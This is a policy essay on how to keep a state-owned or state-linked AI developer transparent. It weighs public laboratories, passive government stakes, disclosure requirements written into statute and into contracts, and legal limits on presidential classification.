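A president who wanted to hide a state-owned developer's work could classify much of it, and neither the Freedom of Information Act nor Congress's existing powers would reliably stop him. A design meant to increase openness therefore has to make classification difficult or deter it. It also has to keep some information secret, because part of what a developer knows would help a thief or a foreign army.

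### What a developer can safely publish

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want developers to publish most of what they know about AI progress and its risks, and to share only particularly sensitive details privately with the government. They argue that publishing the industry's basic technical trends would not help China catch up, because leading developers in both the United States and China probably already understand them. They make an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training data in detail as recently as 2020.

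They also think the public's interest in knowing how far each company has automated its research outweighs commercial secrecy. But they would let companies choose whether to publish those figures, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that developers would withhold the most informative ones.

For dangerous abilities, a sensible rule is to publish the finding and withhold the method. A similar division could work for other material.

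| Material | For the public | For cleared officials and Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests | What testers looked for, the scores, and whether safeguards held | The steps that produced a dangerous result |
| Incidents | What happened and who suffered harm | Flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Military terms of use | Permitted and forbidden uses, and who can grant exceptions | Particular operations |
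| Protection of model weights | The required standard and whether the developer met it | Network layouts and known weaknesses |
| Research methods | Industry-wide trends and older techniques | Recent breakthroughs |

Publishing the finding that a model can break into factory control systems, even without details, also alerts people who might want to steal the model. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly, and a similar delay would help with AI findings. But some weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, so someone independent of the developer should decide when the delay ends.

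### A public laboratory alongside private developers

In their 2024 paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Pascal proposed that the government build its own data centres and train its own models while private developers carried on. They also proposed regulating the private industry like a utility, for example by separating cloud companies from model developers. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacks the commentator Ezra Klein's similar proposal for a "public option" model.

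Sitaraman and Pascal expect a public laboratory to get more scrutiny from Congress, the courts and the press than a company does. Its staff could also check private developers' claims, for instance by measuring how much AI speeds up the laboratory's own research and publishing the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report. However, private developers would not have to reveal anything more, and the laboratory's measurements would be weak evidence about them unless its models were nearly as good as theirs.

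Lockwood, in *A critique of the call for public AI*, thinks the plan would fail because of hiring. He has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI industry, and he calls the hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff" in the paper he is criticising absurd. He says the government would have to offer competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supported its best people. He would rather build on the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which have long used contractors to provide large computing centres.

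Using contractors would make hiring easier but could reduce openness. Lockwood cites UT-Battelle as an example of a successful partner, but this contractor withheld Oak Ridge's misconduct report from a journalist. A public laboratory run by a contractor would need a contract that made all its research records government property.

It would also need far more money. Sitaraman and Pascal cite a budget request of $455 million for an Energy Department AI programme and doubt that it was enough. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure about every nine days. Existing public programmes depend on private companies. A pilot scheme that gives researchers computing power relies on donations from the dominant AI companies, and a contractor built the Pentagon's platform for developing AI.

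Foreign experience is limited, because most governments have subsidised computing power or local companies instead of creating a state developer. Kalash mentions the European Union's "AI factories" and India's support for Sarvam AI, a company in which the Indian state may take a small stake. Switzerland did build a public model, Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025 with its weights, training code and detailed documentation of its training data. No leading American developer publishes as much about its best models. But Apertus was well behind those models and had few dangerous abilities that might have justified secrecy. It shows that a public laboratory can be very open, but not that one would stay open if it were developing frontier models.

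Officials could classify the American laboratory's work because the government would own it. Sitaraman and Pascal expect the government to study any superintelligence in a "closed, classified facility", and they see this as an advantage because it would help contain the system. They may be right, but the public would then learn least about the most important model. Putting the laboratory in a civilian agency and involving many university researchers would make secrecy harder to impose. Publishing the weights of its safer models would make secrecy impossible for those models, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

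### A passive public fund

The separate fund that Kalash proposes would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent trustees with a purely financial duty. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms*, describes a related plan in which companies would pay the government in their existing classes of shares. He cites public funds in Norway, Abu Dhabi and Alaska as precedents. He also thinks the plan would stop companies from reporting large profits to shareholders and none to the tax authorities.

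Norway's fund publishes its holdings and announces how it will vote five days before shareholder meetings. An American fund could do the same, but those disclosures would cover the fund, not OpenAI's safety tests. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* argues that a passive stake brings dividends without the direction that Bernie Sanders promises. A barrier that stops officials from using the shares to interfere in the company also stops them from using the shares to get information about it.

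Kalash partly deals with this by asking for more than shares. In return for public computing power, energy or contracts, a developer might have to give researchers access to its models and place safety documents in escrow, with a third party holding them and releasing them on agreed conditions. He suggests this mainly in case a developer fails, but a serious accident could also trigger the release.

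The barrier would be hard to maintain. News of the proposed 5% government stake in OpenAI came six days after the company delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly warned Sam Altman not to release the model without approval. The same administration had agreed to let AMD and Nvidia export chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. An administration that trades permissions for money could easily bypass its own barrier, so Congress would need to write the barrier into law.

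This design has an advantage over full ownership on classification because it gives officials no new power over the developer's research. It protects existing openness but adds little to it.

### A project with openness in its founding law

Congress could create a government corporation or a public–private project and require disclosure in its statute, as it did when it applied the Freedom of Information Act to Amtrak. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) recommends the Apollo programme over the Manhattan Project as a model because Apollo involved the whole of society. Apollo was also much more open. A 1958 law requires NASA to share information about its work as widely as practicable, and the agency showed its Moon launches live on television.

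The law did not make NASA tell Congress everything. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, a senator revealed that the agency had not disclosed an earlier internal review that severely criticised the spacecraft's builder. The government also ran its spy satellites through a separate agency whose existence it concealed until 1992. Congress could divide civilian and military AI in the same way, but the civilian project would still produce models that could be used as weapons.

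Hastings-Woodhouse describes the internal checks that a single national project would need. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a capability on a predefined list. Employees could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve them. A special inspector general could examine the project's safety work, and the board would need a supermajority to approve the riskiest steps.

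Nearly all of this information would go to the project's leaders and overseers, so the public would depend mainly on the inspector general. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the public gets a redacted version of the Pentagon inspector general's reports to Congress within 60 days. A founding law could also require a published summary of every safety case, the document in which staff argue that the next step is safe.

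One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at American nuclear weapons sites. In 2018 the Energy Department restricted the safety board's access to information and staff, and the next year Congress responded by strengthening its right of access in law. The executive can therefore obstruct an overseer without classifying anything new, so it helps if the law states exactly what the overseer may see.

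Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a joint project between the United States, its allies and private companies. Belfield argues that nobody could hide such a project the way the US government hid the Manhattan Project, because allies and investors would demand to know the terms before paying, and several countries would debate the cost in public. He gives the F-35 fighter as an example of such a partnership. Canada's experience with that aircraft supports his argument. In 2012 its auditor general reported that the defence department had not told Parliament the full expected cost.

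Belfield also suggests showing redacted risk assessments and test results to rival states, to reassure them that the project is not preparing an attack. A summary that is safe to show Beijing should also be safe to publish. He warns that secrecy can be dangerous, as in the Cold War, when it contributed to false American fears that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles than the United States. But adding partners gives spies more opportunities, and allies can prevent disclosure because governments that share intelligence usually need each other's consent to publish it.

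An international AGI project set up by treaty could still keep its records secret. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that gives the United States 52% of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block a release but not approve one alone. The draft does not require the project to publish safety reports or list their publication as a major decision, so the United States could apparently keep them secret by a simple majority.

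The draft follows the example of Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite network. COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Congress had declared that COMSAT was not a government agency. International organisations usually have legal immunity that protects their archives, so a similar AI project might fall outside every member's records law. The treaty would need its own rules on access to records, like those the World Bank has had since 2010, under which it publishes any document not covered by a list of exceptions.

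### Disclosure written into contracts

The government could also leave developers in private hands and make openness a condition of buying from them. A contract could require the developer to publish the agreed terms of use, report serious incidents to Congress, admit government auditors and let outside evaluators publish their findings.

Publishing the terms of use might be the most valuable of these. Outsiders cannot tell whether the limits that OpenAI says are in its Pentagon contracts add anything to existing law. The full text would help settle that, and officials could redact operational details.

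Many defence contractors must already tell the Pentagon about cyberattacks within 72 hours, which sets a precedent for reporting AI incidents. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act would set the same deadline for reporting critical AI incidents to the government, including those involving models a company uses only internally. Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report if an internal model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research. Contracts could include both rules and require that Congress receive a copy of each report.

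The evaluators would need to be independent of both the developers and the government. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. But they do depend on government money, which could make them reluctant to embarrass the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* objects that the evaluator in OpenAI's own plan for federal rules could not block a model's release. For openness, an evaluator's ability to publish without permission from the developer or the agency matters more than its power to block a release.

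The main weakness of contracts is that the parties can agree to change them. The Pentagon and a developer might both prefer secrecy and drop the clauses that require openness, and the public could not then enforce them. Congress could make the clauses compulsory, but a developer could then refuse the work, since defence contracts bring in so little of its income. Attaching the same conditions to federal land or public computing power might give the government more leverage.

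A badly drafted contract could increase secrecy, because officials can classify work that a developer produces for the government. If the Pentagon commissioned a safety report on a commercial model, it might gain the power to classify a document that the developer could otherwise publish. The contract should therefore require the developer to publish its own report on the commercial version, and keep any military tests separate.

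### Limits on classification

The president sets most classification rules by executive order and can rewrite them. In 1988 the Supreme Court said that the president's authority over national security secrets comes mainly from the Constitution, so a president might challenge a law that forced him to disclose them. Still, Congress has required disclosure before. In 1992 it created an independent board to release records about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. The board could overrule the agencies that held the records, and only the president could overrule the board. Later presidents still postponed some releases beyond the law's 2017 deadline. But a president who had to sign each refusal to release records would find it harder to hide a whole AI project than officials who could classify documents themselves.

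In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) suggests a way to give the president a reason to share information with Congress. Congress would ban the government from using advanced AI in sensitive work, such as criminal investigations and domestic intelligence, unless Congress had passed a law approving the particular system. To get approval, the president would have to submit a description of the system, its safeguards and its test results. The approval could expire after a set time, or become void if a required report did not arrive.

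At present, an administration can withhold a report and keep using the model. Under O'Keefe's plan, an administration that did so could lose the right to use the model. Congress could apply the same rule to a state-owned developer's permission to train its next model, or to the renewal of a contract. Legislators could still review classified information, because the plan would give them a new research office with cleared experts, secure computers and separate staff for the majority and minority parties. Classification could still keep the information from the public, so the law would also have to require an unclassified summary.

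O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked Congress might block useful systems. A majority loyal to the president could instead approve whatever he sent, but the minority's own experts would still have seen the test results before the vote.
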